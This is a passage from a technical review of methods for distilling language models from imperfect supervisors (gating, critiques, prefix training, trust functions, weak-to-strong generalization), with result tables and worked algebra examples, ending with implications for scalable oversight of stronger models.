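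The researchers also varied the gate's strictness, using five attempts and the smaller mathematics student. Requiring three passes gave the best score on all three contests: 64.4 on AIME 2025, 73.1 on AIME 2026 and 58.0 on the HMMT competition, compared with 61.1, 71.2 and 54.3 for ordinary distillation. Requiring only one or two passes gained less, and requiring all five lowered the HMMT score to 52.0. The pass rates above explain both results, since requiring one pass admits nearly every prompt, while requiring all five rejects two thirds of the prompts that the supervisor gets right 80% of the time.

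The exact peak is less certain. The two-of-three gate makes almost the same decisions as the three-of-five gate, but it scored 55.7 on HMMT, compared with 58.0 for the three-of-five gate. Evidently, chance or a difference in training length can change the HMMT score by about two points.

### Passing the gate and failing from the student's state

TGOPD tests the supervisor on the prompt, but the supervisor gives feedback on states the student reaches. In the algebra example, the supervisor would solve 3(x − 4) = x + 6 in all three attempts, so the gate would open. Training would then reward the student for writing "−3" after the lost sign.

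A supervisor probably often passes the gate but still gives unreliable feedback on states the student reaches. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, the supervisor's accuracy on solvable problems fell from 82% at the start to 29% late in the student's wrong rollouts. A supervisor that is right 82% of the time passes the gate in 91% of cases. The gate can therefore screen out problems that are too hard for the supervisor, but it doesn't catch errors the supervisor adopts from the student. TGOPD's experiments may understate this difficulty, because the student and supervisor began as the same model and probably still write alike.

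A developer could apply the same test to states by having the supervisor finish the solution from each one. With three attempts at each of eight cuts, that takes 24 continuations per rollout, compared with three per prompt. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which uses only the student's ordinary rollouts and their final rewards. Its method, AOPD (Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation), favours the supervisor's choice at a state only if that choice would help the student succeed. Such an estimate rests on an identity:

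$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}\big[A(s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

Here A(s, a) is how much token a raises the student's chance of success from state s. The left side is about tokens the supervisor would choose, but the right side can be computed using only tokens the student chose. If the supervisor gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, each appearance of that token counts three times.

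This method avoids rewarding "−3" after the lost sign, however sure the supervisor is, because the rollouts that contain it fail. It works less well for rare corrections. If the student writes "Wait" in 1 of 100 attempts and the supervisor would write it in 30, each appearance is weighted 30 times, and the estimate depends on a few rollouts. The paper reports gains over both distillation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and medical questions.

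### When the supervisor's own attempt failed

A gate on the prompt can also discard good feedback, since a supervisor that can't finish a problem may still score most of the student's lines sensibly. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin et al., 2026) examines how much of this feedback to keep in offline distillation. This method collects the student's rollouts and the supervisor's probabilities once and reuses them throughout training, so the student trains on a bad target many times.

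Their supervisor, Qwen3-8B, tries each problem once. A copy of the student then trains only on feedback for the problems that the supervisor solved. For each token in the remaining rollouts, the method computes

$$\ell_t=\log \pi_+(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\rho(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where ρ is the student before this training and π₊ is the copy after it. If the copy gives a token 0.30 and the original gave it 0.20, ℓ is log 1.5, or +0.41. Ai and colleagues call this the token's learnability. They average it over a rollout and then weight all the feedback on that rollout by 0.35 if the average is high and steady, by 0.15 if it is low or erratic, and by 0.25 otherwise. Feedback on the solved problems keeps its full weight of 1.

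With a 4-billion-parameter student, the averages over three mathematics contests were:

| Weight of feedback where the supervisor failed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full | 55.0 |
| Zero | 55.5 |
| The same reduced weight for every rollout | 56.4 |
| Weight set by learnability | 57.1 |

Two thirds of the 2.1-point gain over full weight came from reducing the feedback's weight by the same amount everywhere, which requires no learnability signal. Removing the feedback entirely did worse than this uniform reduction. Part of the reason may be that one attempt is a poor test of whether the supervisor can solve a problem. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time fails a single attempt one time in five, so the "failed" group will include problems it can usually solve.

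Learnability could be high even for tokens that lead to a wrong answer. For example, practice on solved problems might make the student better at dividing −6 by 2, and "−3" would then become more likely after the lost sign. Ai and colleagues say that a positive learnability value doesn't mean a token is correct. They also found that weighting individual tokens did worse (56.2 at best) than weighting whole rollouts. A low value may occur exactly where the student went wrong and most needs the supervisor's correction.

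The extra training run brings the total to about 22 GPU-hours. Plain offline distillation takes half that, and methods that generate new rollouts throughout training take 36 to 48.

### Training the supervisor on student prefixes

Besides checking feedback, a developer can train the supervisor to handle student text better. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how badly Qwen3-4B performs on student text, did this with a method called SPTA (Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation). SPTA takes one student rollout per problem and cuts it at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length. The supervisor writes eight continuations from the cut, and reinforcement learning favours those that reach the right answer. Only the supervisor's own tokens are used for training, so it doesn't learn to imitate the student's part. The developer then freezes the supervisor and runs ordinary distillation.

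Suppose the prefix ends with the lost sign, and the supervisor recovers only if it writes "Wait", which it does with probability 0.30. There is then a 94% chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers, and training makes "Wait" more likely. If the probability were 0.01, there would be a 92% chance that all eight fail, in which case they would all get the same reward and the supervisor would learn nothing from them. SPTA can therefore strengthen the supervisor's existing tendency to correct errors, but it will rarely create that tendency.

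The habit evidently existed, because continuation accuracy rose at every cut.

| Share of student rollout kept | Qwen3-4B, before | After | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.99 | 54.39 | 46.63 | 49.14 |
| 25% | 32.76 | 50.46 | 40.32 | 44.80 |
| 50% | 28.91 | 49.88 | 37.08 | 43.36 |
| 90% | 22.36 | 47.68 | 36.51 | 43.83 |

The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems without a prefix by 6.60 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing such problems into the training but did not test this. The other supervisor improved at both tasks, so the loss isn't inevitable.

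To find out whether the supervisors had simply benefited from more training, they ran a control with the same algorithm and number of updates, starting from bare problems. The students' average scores were:

| Supervisor and student | Original supervisor | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.52 | 31.97 | 35.30 |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 30.20 | 32.36 | 33.23 |
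| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 41.97 | not run | 42.79 |

SPTA's gains over the original supervisor are 3.78, 3.03 and 0.82 points. The last pairing has no separate control because JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B is itself a product of ordinary reinforcement learning on the student's starting model. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating that pairing's 0.82-point gain as an established improvement, since they have no repeated runs.

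Ordinary extra training produced almost none of the gain in the Qwen pairing, but about 70% of it in the DeepSeek pairing. This makes sense because the DeepSeek supervisor initially had much less trouble with its student's text.

At the 90% cut, repair raised accuracy by 25 points for Qwen3-4B and by 7 for the DeepSeek supervisor, but their students gained similar amounts. Qwen3-4B's weaker starts may have limited its student's gains. It may also be that SPTA rewards the supervisor's actions, while the student learns from the supervisor's scores. The R2S method in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* trains those scores directly.

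### Preparing once or keeping up with the student

The student changes during distillation, so prefixes from the untrained student become less and less like the ones the supervisor has to score. A developer can prepare the supervisor once and accept this mismatch, or keep collecting new prefixes as the student trains.

Zhang and colleagues tried one refresh in the Qwen pairing. They took prefixes from the distilled student, trained the supervisor on them, and distilled again. The student's average rose from 35.30 to 36.57. Both models also had a second round of training, so the fresh prefixes may not explain the gain.

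Prep-OPD, the method of Ma and colleagues, trains the supervisor with 128 steps of reinforcement learning on prefixes from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter student, then keeps the supervisor fixed.

| Supervisor | Accuracy alone | Accuracy from student prefixes | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 | 45.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 | 45.35 |
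| Prepared on student prefixes | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 | 47.65 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the supervisor's problem-solving by 3.80 points but, if anything, made its student slightly worse. Preparation on prefixes helped the student with or without handoffs, in which the supervisor writes a short stretch of the student's rollout. A handoff begins when the supervisor's most likely next token is a reflection word such as "wait" and none of the student's five most likely tokens is such a word.

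Ma and colleagues report a gain of 8.28 points over ordinary distillation. Handoffs account for 5.98 of those points and preparation for the other 2.30. The gain from preparation seems reliable, since the averages over three training runs differ by a similar amount, 2.20.

They also reused the prepared supervisor for a 0.6-billion-parameter student whose text it had never seen. That student averaged 30.80, compared with 29.64 when the handoffs came from the supervisor trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Preparation therefore carries over at least partly to a related student, so preparing the supervisor once seems a reasonable default. Neither team compared this with repeated refreshing using equal resources.

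### Putting a critique in view

CriticOPD, the method that *Recovering Reliable Supervision* proposes, leaves the supervisor's parameters alone and changes what it has in front of it. It builds on the finding that a supervisor can often point out an error that it would follow when continuing. Correct rollouts get ordinary distillation. For an incorrect one:

1. The supervisor reads the problem, the right answer and the student's numbered paragraphs, then lists the errors with a short fix for each.
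2. The method cuts the rollout just after the last paragraph on the list, so the errors stay in the text.
3. The student reads the critique and the right answer and writes a new ending.
4. The supervisor scores the new ending with the same feedback in view.
5. The student trains on those scores without the feedback in its prompt.

In the algebra example, the signal was zero when the supervisor gave "Wait" the same probability as the student, 0.01. With a note about the lost sign in its context, the supervisor might give "Wait" 0.90, which raises the signal to log(0.90/0.01), or +4.50. The student also has the note in its context, so it will write the correction instead of producing it only once in a hundred attempts.

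In general, the new signal is the ordinary one plus a term for the effect of the critique c:

$$A_t^{\text{fb}}=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}+\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t,c)}{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The researchers measured the sum at the 132 points where they had compared a correction with a continuation of the error. The correction's lead grew from 0.24 per token to 1.47.

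The supervisor's continuation accuracy also rose, from 14% on the original rollouts to 67% on the rewrites, when it continued from states three quarters of the way from the cut to the end. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the supervisor sees feedback that includes the right answer and can copy it. The student's success rate without the feedback rose from 3% to 16%, which is a fairer indication of how much better the rewritten text is.

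Over six mathematics benchmarks and three runs, the trained students' average score rose 4.57 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student (from 50.08 to 54.65) and 4.06 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter one (from 34.80 to 38.86). A method based on handoffs came within a point of CriticOPD at both sizes.

The ablations used one run each with the larger student, so differences of half a point mean little.

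| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 54.57 |
| Critique without the right answer | 53.72 |
| Right answer without the critique | 48.67 |
| Generic feedback in place of both | 53.11 |
| Critique only, supervisor writes the new ending | 53.06 |
| Critique only, supervisor scores without seeing it | 52.53 |

Giving the student only the answer was worse than ordinary distillation. The researchers think the student then learned to state answers without deriving them. Generic feedback kept about two thirds of the gain, which is more surprising. Much of the benefit apparently comes from making the student try again after its error, and the content of the critique adds about a point and a half. Keeping the critique in view during scoring adds 1.19 points compared with the version without the right answer.

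Training also slightly improved recovery. The CriticOPD student finished correctly from incorrect prefixes on OlympiadBench problems 2.3 percentage points more often than the ordinarily distilled student (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.6). There was no difference on average when they started from correct prefixes.

### Costs and the need for answers

| Method | Extra computation | Where it needs right answers |
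|---|---|---|
| TGOPD | Three supervisor answers per prompt | To check the supervisor's answers and reward the student's |
| Learnability weights | One supervisor answer per problem and a second training run | To check the supervisor's answers |
| SPTA | Reinforcement learning for the supervisor, again for each refresh | To reward the supervisor's continuations |
| Prep-OPD | Reinforcement learning for the supervisor, once | To reward the supervisor's continuations |
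| CriticOPD | A critique and a new ending for each wrong rollout | To find wrong rollouts and inform the critique |

Published computation figures are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues report 12.4% less computation than the strongest competing method, but they count only the student's training, not the supervisor's preparation. CriticOPD used 0.42 times the total training computation of ordinary distillation, even though each step takes more computation, because its best version came at step 40 instead of step 80. With the smaller student, both methods peaked at step 40, so that saving would disappear.

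The methods also differ in when they need known answers, which may matter more. TGOPD and CriticOPD need one for every prompt the student trains on. Even the version of CriticOPD that leaves out the right answer needs it to tell which rollouts are wrong. SPTA needs answers only while it prepares the supervisor, so a developer could in principle prepare a supervisor on problems with known answers and then distil on problems without them. Whether the repair would carry over is untested, because Zhang and colleagues drew both sets of problems from the same collection.

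R2S comes closest to working without answers, because it can choose among the supervisor's takeovers by a vote.

### Is a repaired supervisor better calibrated?

The evidence for these repairs is almost entirely accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher continuation accuracy doesn't establish better calibration of the token scores or a better ability to locate errors. Their reward gives no direct reason to expect either, since it is 1 for a right answer whether or not the supervisor was confident.

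SPTA could improve the supervisor's calibration just by raising its accuracy. Qwen3-4B's accuracy at the 90% cut rose from 0.22 to 0.48. Suppose its confidence there averaged 0.90 both before and after SPTA. The gap between confidence and accuracy would then shrink from 0.68 to 0.42. But the supervisor would still be badly overconfident, and its confidence might be no better at separating the states where it succeeds from those where it fails. Reinforcement learning could also have raised its confidence along with its accuracy. Either way, a confidence cut-off fitted to the original supervisor would need to be refitted.

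In CriticOPD, the supervisor scored corrections above errors by a wider margin when it saw a critique, which is the only direct evidence of better token scores. This shows improved ranking at states where a correction was needed, and the improvement depends on the critique. When the supervisor criticised solutions without being given the right answer, between 19% and 27% of the errors it flagged were not real. If it saw one of these false alarms, it would probably give high scores to a "correction" of a sound line, and would look just as confident as when the critique was right.

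## What can be done when nobody can check the supervisor?

Nearly all of these repairs use correct answers at some point. Scalable oversight concerns tasks that may have no known correct answers, such as a long proof or a large body of code that no available person or program can verify. A developer can't measure continuation accuracy on such a task or fit a confidence cut-off to it, and so has little evidence of the supervisor's reliability beyond the supervisor's own output.

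The student may also be the stronger of the two, and so more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose a student judges 90% of steps correctly and its supervisor 80%, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions they disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the student is right in 18 of those, so feedback that always moves the student towards the supervisor would do more harm than good. If the accuracies were swapped, the supervisor would be the stronger one, as in most distillation experiments, and the same feedback would help in 18 of the 26 cases.

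### Letting the student keep its own answers

Burns and colleagues simulated this situation by training strong models on weak models' labels for tasks that do have answers. Their measure is how much of the gap the student recovers between its supervisor and a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

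If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. A negative value means the student did worse than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that lets the student hold on to its own answers. If p is the student's prediction, p_w the weak label and ŷ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_w,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,p)$$

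where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicting p when the target is something else. This amounts to training on a blend of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.5. The blended label is 0.45, so the student can go on answering "no". Ordinary training would pull it towards 0.9. The loss helps if the student's leanings are mostly right to begin with, so it replaces trust in the supervisor's confidence with trust in the student's.

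### Supervisors away from their training data

In these experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) also tested a supervisor on data unlike its training data. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was a much stronger vision model. On ordinary photographs, the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, so the student recovered about 61% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When the supervisor labelled photographs distorted in ways it had not trained on, the student did worse than the supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of distortion.

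They also tested three datasets in which the data change for natural reasons. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| What changes | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, confidence loss | Student, three supervisors weighted equally | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos from new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
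| Satellite images from other years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

The confidence loss proposed by Burns and colleagues improved results by about a point on two datasets and worsened them by about a point on the third. On product reviews by new customers, it recovered less of the gap than ordinary training did in all three pairings of models.

RAVEN is the paper's own method, and it finds the more reliable supervisors without any correct labels for the new data. It trains several weak supervisors from different random starting points. The student first learns from the examples on which they all agree. After that it learns from every example, using a weighted mix of the supervisors' labels p_i, and training adjusts the weights θ_i along with the student:

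$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(\sum_i\theta_i p_i,\;p\Big)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\mathrm{CE}(p_i,p),\qquad \sum_i\theta_i=1$$

The right-hand side shows that, for a given student, the loss falls fastest if weight moves to the supervisor whose labels the student already predicts best. Choosing supervisors this way would be circular if the student's predictions were no better than chance, so training starts with the easy examples. The student is also only a simple classifier on fixed, pretrained features, and such a classifier presumably fits consistent labels more easily than scattered mistakes. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight.

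On these images, RAVEN raised the share of the gap recovered from 10.4% with equal weighting to 16.1%. The paper reports this as a 55% relative improvement, but more than four fifths of the gap remained. RAVEN also depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. In the main experiments they differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the diversity of human annotators. Three radiologists with the same training might all misread images from a new scanner in the same way, and RAVEN would then treat those cases as the easy ones.

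A shift doesn't always do this much damage. In one experiment, a supervisor trained to judge whether answers were helpful had to judge whether they were harmless. The student recovered 22% of the gap with this supervisor and 23% with one trained on harmlessness, but it had three times as many examples in the first case. RAVEN raised the 22% to 59%.

### Predicting which labels are right

With only one supervisor there is no agreement to measure, but its internal activity may contain evidence about its reliability. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Their method has four steps:

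1. The supervisor answers questions from a labelled dataset, and the method records its last-layer hidden state at the final token of each answer.
2. A small neural network, the trust function, learns to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was right.
3. The supervisor answers questions from a new dataset without labels, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

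The supervisor already computes its hidden states when it writes its answers, so the trust function adds little computation, but it needs a fair amount of labelled data. On chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The comparison below gives every method the same number of answers to train on. "Token confidence" is the length-adjusted likelihood of an answer.

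| Task, supervisor and student | Before training | Random answers | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | – | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | – | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
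| MATH500, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B and 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The MATH500 row is the most informative. Training on randomly chosen answers left the student worse than before training, and choosing answers by token confidence made it worse still. Stated confidence did slightly better than random choice but also left the student below its starting point, while the trust function recovered nearly all of the gain from correct labels. The AIME row is less informative about label quality, because randomly chosen answers gave the student almost three quarters of the full gain even though the supervisor solves only about 4% of AIME problems. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve from reinforcement learning even with poor rewards, which is why Uzunoğlu and colleagues added the test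 with Llama.

Token confidence did not always trail the trust function by so much. On general knowledge, including five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt before measuring its token confidence raised the results in the first two rows to 86.5 and 77.9. A 4-billion-parameter chess student did slightly better with token confidence (36.9) than with the trust function (35.4).

On chess, the trust function beat correct labels. The student scored 43.6 when the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, so most of that lead comes from the choice of puzzles. Correct labels did better when OLMo2-1B supervised a 13-billion-parameter student on chess, where the student scored 54.5 with correct labels and 41.5 with the trust function.

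### When the trust function is in unfamiliar territory

A trust function can itself be wrong about data unlike its training data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones on five multiple-choice benchmarks, after three kinds of training.

| What the trust function learned from | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.82 | 0.015 |
| MMLU, another set of multiple-choice questions | 0.92 | 0.026 |
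| Chess puzzles | 0.56 | 0.034 |

Oddly, the trust function did better on new benchmarks than on the ones it had trained on. The researchers attribute this to having about 100,000 labelled examples from MMLU and far fewer from the other benchmarks. Overlap between the training and test questions may be a bigger reason. MMLU comes with a training file of about 100,000 questions compiled from other question sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which supply three of the five test benchmarks. If the researchers used that file, the trust function had already learned which of the supervisor's answers were right on many of the questions it later had to score.

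The results on individual benchmarks fit this suspicion. With Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, the AUROC was at least 0.997 on those three benchmarks, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The two lower figures are probably a better guide to a new set of questions, and both are still well above chance. In mathematics, a trust function trained on one collection of problems had an AUROC of 0.83 on a harder collection, though 31% of the answers it kept from the harder collection were wrong.

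After training on chess, the trust function could barely rank answers to multiple-choice questions, yet its calibration error stayed low, probably because its scores stayed close to the average success rate. A developer without labels would see ordinary-looking trust scores and have no sign that they had stopped working.

Even a good ranking doesn't show how many answers to keep. The experiments on general knowledge and mathematics set that number partly by counting the supervisor's correct answers, which requires the answer key. For practical use, Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing a cut-off on a small labelled sample from the new data, much as Jung and colleagues do. If r is the error rate among the n sample answers above the cut-off, the rule accepts the cut-off when

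$$r+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

where α is the highest tolerable error rate and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. In one test with α = 0.1, this kept 16.1% of the answers, and their error rate stayed below the limit. If the observed error rate is 5% and δ is 0.10, the sample needs about 460 accepted answers.

Those 460 answers have to come from the new distribution, and someone has to know which are right. A second predictor that judged when to trust the first would need the same labels. So a trust function can extend checking from well-labelled tasks to similar ones with few labels, but someone still has to judge which tasks are similar.

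In all of these tests, the supervisor answered each question from the beginning without any text from the student, so its hidden states never reflected a student's mistake, such as a lost minus sign. In on-policy distillation, the supervisor would read the student's text, mistakes included, and the mix of states would change with every update to the student. It is still unknown how well a trust function would work under those conditions.

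### Does the student inherit its supervisor's calibration?

A student that learns from a weak supervisor may later have to judge its own work, so its calibration matters too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state a bound that links it to the supervisor's. For yes-or-no questions it amounts to

$$\big|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\big|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

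where d is the average KL divergence from the supervisor's predictions to the student's. With d = 0.01 the right side is about 0.10, so a supervisor with an ECE of 0.05 could have a student with an ECE of at most 0.15. As the disagreement shrinks to zero, the two calibration errors should become equal.

The bound can't hold without some further condition, because a tiny change in predictions can completely change how often each level of confidence is right. Suppose half of all questions have the answer "yes" and the supervisor always gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. It is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell the two kinds of question apart. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when that is the answer and 0.49 when it isn't, the disagreement d is about 0.0002, so the bound allows an ECE of 0.014. But the student's answer is right every time at a confidence of 0.51,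 so its true calibration error is 0.49.

The experiments support a looser version of the claim. Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to judge which of two responses was less harmful, using labels from weaker models. With longer training, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's level. The largest GPT-2 student even became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. Imitation improved calibration only because these supervisors were well calibrated, with ECEs of about 0.04 and 0.05. Imitating an overconfident supervisor would presumably make the student overconfident. Since supervisors are often worse calibrated on unfamiliar data, a student that imitates one on such data could learn its poor calibration as well as its wrong labels.

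### Asking for a critique instead of an answer

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model provides only a critique, which can be as general as a suggestion to check the signs. The strong model then revises its answer using its own knowledge.

Without any training, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its score rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 AIME problems, a different pair of models solved two more.

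Part of the gain may come from making a second attempt. The experiments can't rule this out, because they don't include a revision without a critique. The researchers did test bad critiques, where possible reusing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On IFEval, the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts was 77.8% without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 88.0% with bad ones, so most of the gain there didn't depend on good advice. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%, so bad critiques removed the whole gain.

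In their training method, On-Policy Critique Distillation (OPCD), the strong model is the student and learns from these critiques. It writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model revises them. A copy of the strong model that sees the critique then supervises the student, which does not see it, on each token of the original answer. OPCD uses a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct.

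This filter still requires an answer key, even though the weak critic doesn't have to know the answer. A developer with an answer key could also reward correct answers directly, and the experiments don't compare OPCD with this simpler option. Without the filter, some misleading critiques would become training targets, and the results on GPQA Diamond suggest that these could cancel the benefit.

OPCD raised the IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted to the end of training. The evidence on science questions is much weaker. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best epoch but had fallen to 39.3% by the last. The test had only 121 questions, and the best epoch was chosen using those same questions.

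### Asking for a direction instead of a target

A weak supervisor can also be useful for how it has changed. Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and rewards the student for each token by

$$r(v)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(v\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(v\mid s)$$

The student also pays a penalty, with weight α, for moving away from its starting point π_S. In the ideal case, training ends at

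$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_S\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the algebra example, suppose that the student is already better than the small model at interrupting itself after the lost sign. With α = 1 and the choice reduced to two options, the probabilities might be:

| Next step | Small model before | Small model after | Student at the start | Student after imitation | Student after Direct-OPD |
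|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| More algebra | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Imitating the small model would halve the student's chance of correcting the error, because the small model still usually carries on. Direct-OPD would nearly double that chance, because reinforcement learning made the small model four times as likely to stop. In the experiments, a small model improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, and using that change to train a 4-billion-parameter student raised the student's score from 72.5% to 77.6%.

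The theory behind Direct-OPD treats the log-ratio as a stand-in for the reward the small model was trained on, which came from checking answers. The method therefore needs answers for the small model's problems but not for the student's. It also assumes that what helped the small model will help the student.

It also has a problem with unfamiliar states. The small model scores text that the stronger student wrote, and a ratio can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0004 earns the same reward as a rise from 0.10 to 0.40. One student averaged 48.8% on two years of AIME problems when its training answers could run to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6% when they could run to 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that the signal late in an answer is strong but unreliable, because by then the text is far from what the small model would write. They also found that higher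 reward during training didn't consistently go with better scores.

### What carries over from mathematics

Any language model that scores the next token can follow an error in the preceding text, so the inherited errors found in mathematics are likely to occur in oversight too. A weak supervisor may be even more prone to them, because the weaker model in Zu and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the stronger model's partial solutions.

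This also makes continuation accuracy a poor test of a weak supervisor. If a strong student is right 90% of the time, a supervisor that simply continues whatever the student has written will also have a continuation accuracy of about 90%, even though it catches no errors. With a stronger student, researchers should instead measure how often the supervisor objects to wrong steps and how often it objects to right ones.

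Critiques and practice on student prefixes are less likely to help when the student is stronger than the supervisor. A supervisor that can solve 3(x − 4) = x + 6 on its own has the knowledge to reject x = −3, and a critique or some practice can help it use that knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't understand a proof lacks the knowledge these repairs depend on. The measured effect sizes won't transfer either. The steep fall in continuation accuracy along wrong rollouts came from a weaker student's mistakes on problems that its supervisor could usually solve, whereas the supervisor may be unable to detect the mistakes left in a stronger student's work.

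Researchers could study this using problems with known answers. A strong student would write solutions, and a weaker supervisor would score or criticise them at several points without seeing the answers. The researchers would then count the errors the supervisor caught and its false alarms at each level of confidence. None of the weak-to-strong experiments described here does this. In most, the supervisor labels questions and never sees the student's work. Direct-OPD does use the student's text, but it measures only how good the student becomes.
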